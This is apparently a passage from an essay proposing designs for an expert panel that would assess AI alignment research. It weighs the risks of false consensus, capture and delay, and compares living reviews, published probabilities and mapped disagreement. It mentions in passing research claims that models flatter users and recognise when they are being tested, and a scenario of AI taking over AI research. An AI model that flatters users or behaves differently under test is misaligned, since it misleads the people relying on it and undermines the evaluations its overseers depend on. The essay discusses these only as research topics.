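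The warning about false consensus applies more strongly to alignment than to climate science. Governments approving a climate summary argue over findings that most researchers already accept. Researchers themselves disagree about the third claim, so a statement would have to be vague for both Yampolskiy and LeCun to accept it.

Companies or governments could capture an AI panel. Companies control the models and employ many of the experts. Almost all the leading developers are in the United States and China, so line-by-line approval would let either country object to findings about its own industry. The panel could avoid this by giving governments no vote on the text, as existing AI assessments do, but governments might then feel less committed to it.

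IPCC reports take three to four years, and a delay that long would do more harm in alignment research than it does in climate science. If Christiano is right about the next three years, an assessment commissioned today on the IPCC's schedule would arrive too late. Even if he is wrong, it would mostly describe obsolete systems.

A less obvious danger is that a panel closes a question too early, as the early ozone panels did with surface reactions. Alignment research is younger, and an official list of promising methods could draw funding and researchers away from a method that nobody has taken seriously yet. A panel can reduce this risk by grading claims about what researchers have observed and leaving research priorities to others.

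### Four possible designs

These objections count most heavily against a single large report that tries to speak for the whole field. Smaller designs avoid some of them:

| Design | Best use | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow standing panel | Questions with few enough studies for every member to read | Members share the same blind spots |
| Living reviews with graded claims | Claims that researchers can test on current models | A formal grade makes weak studies look authoritative |
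| Published individual probabilities | Predictions about future systems | Precise numbers hide how little supports them |
| Mapped disagreement | Disputes that come from different assumptions | Poorly supported views get equal space |

A living review is a systematic review that its authors update whenever important new studies appear. It would suit the claims about models flattering users and recognising tests, since researchers can repeat the key experiments on each new model. Navaie's proposed code for alignment research could help by making papers easier to compare. Its levels of disclosure would let researchers share sensitive details with selected reviewers when full publication would be dangerous or reveal company secrets.

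The survey by Saeri and colleagues is a working example of how to collect probabilities. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see each other's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their own. This reduces the influence of famous participants and lets people clear up misunderstandings. The experts rated severity over three rounds, and only for risks they knew well.

The survey also shows what a panel should do differently. Its scenario with "pragmatic" safeguards was deliberately brief, so experts may have imagined quite different policies. And because the answers were anonymous, readers can't see who employs the expert behind each estimate. A panel could keep names private during discussion and publish them with the final estimates, though some company employees would probably refuse to take part.

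Probabilities alone don't explain why people disagree. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, expect AI to change society gradually, as electricity did, and think people can keep control of it by fairly ordinary means. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they discuss why it is hard to find a middle ground between their view and *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI rapidly takes over AI research. An average of the two positions would describe a future that neither side expects.

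A map of the disagreement would instead list the assumptions behind each view, such as how much AI can speed up its own development, and the evidence that would change each side's mind. Sceptics and worried researchers can evidently work together, since Narayanan was a senior adviser to the February 2026 safety report and Kapoor was one of its writers.

The most practical arrangement would be a standing panel of perhaps 15 people who maintain living reviews of testable claims and publish their individual estimates and reasons for everything else. The panel could also ask people who disagree to predict how well current alignment methods will work on the next generation of models. New models arrive every few months, so within two years the panel would have a record of whose predictions were right. That record might not carry over to systems far more capable than people, but it would be better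 evidence than anyone has now about whose judgement to trust.
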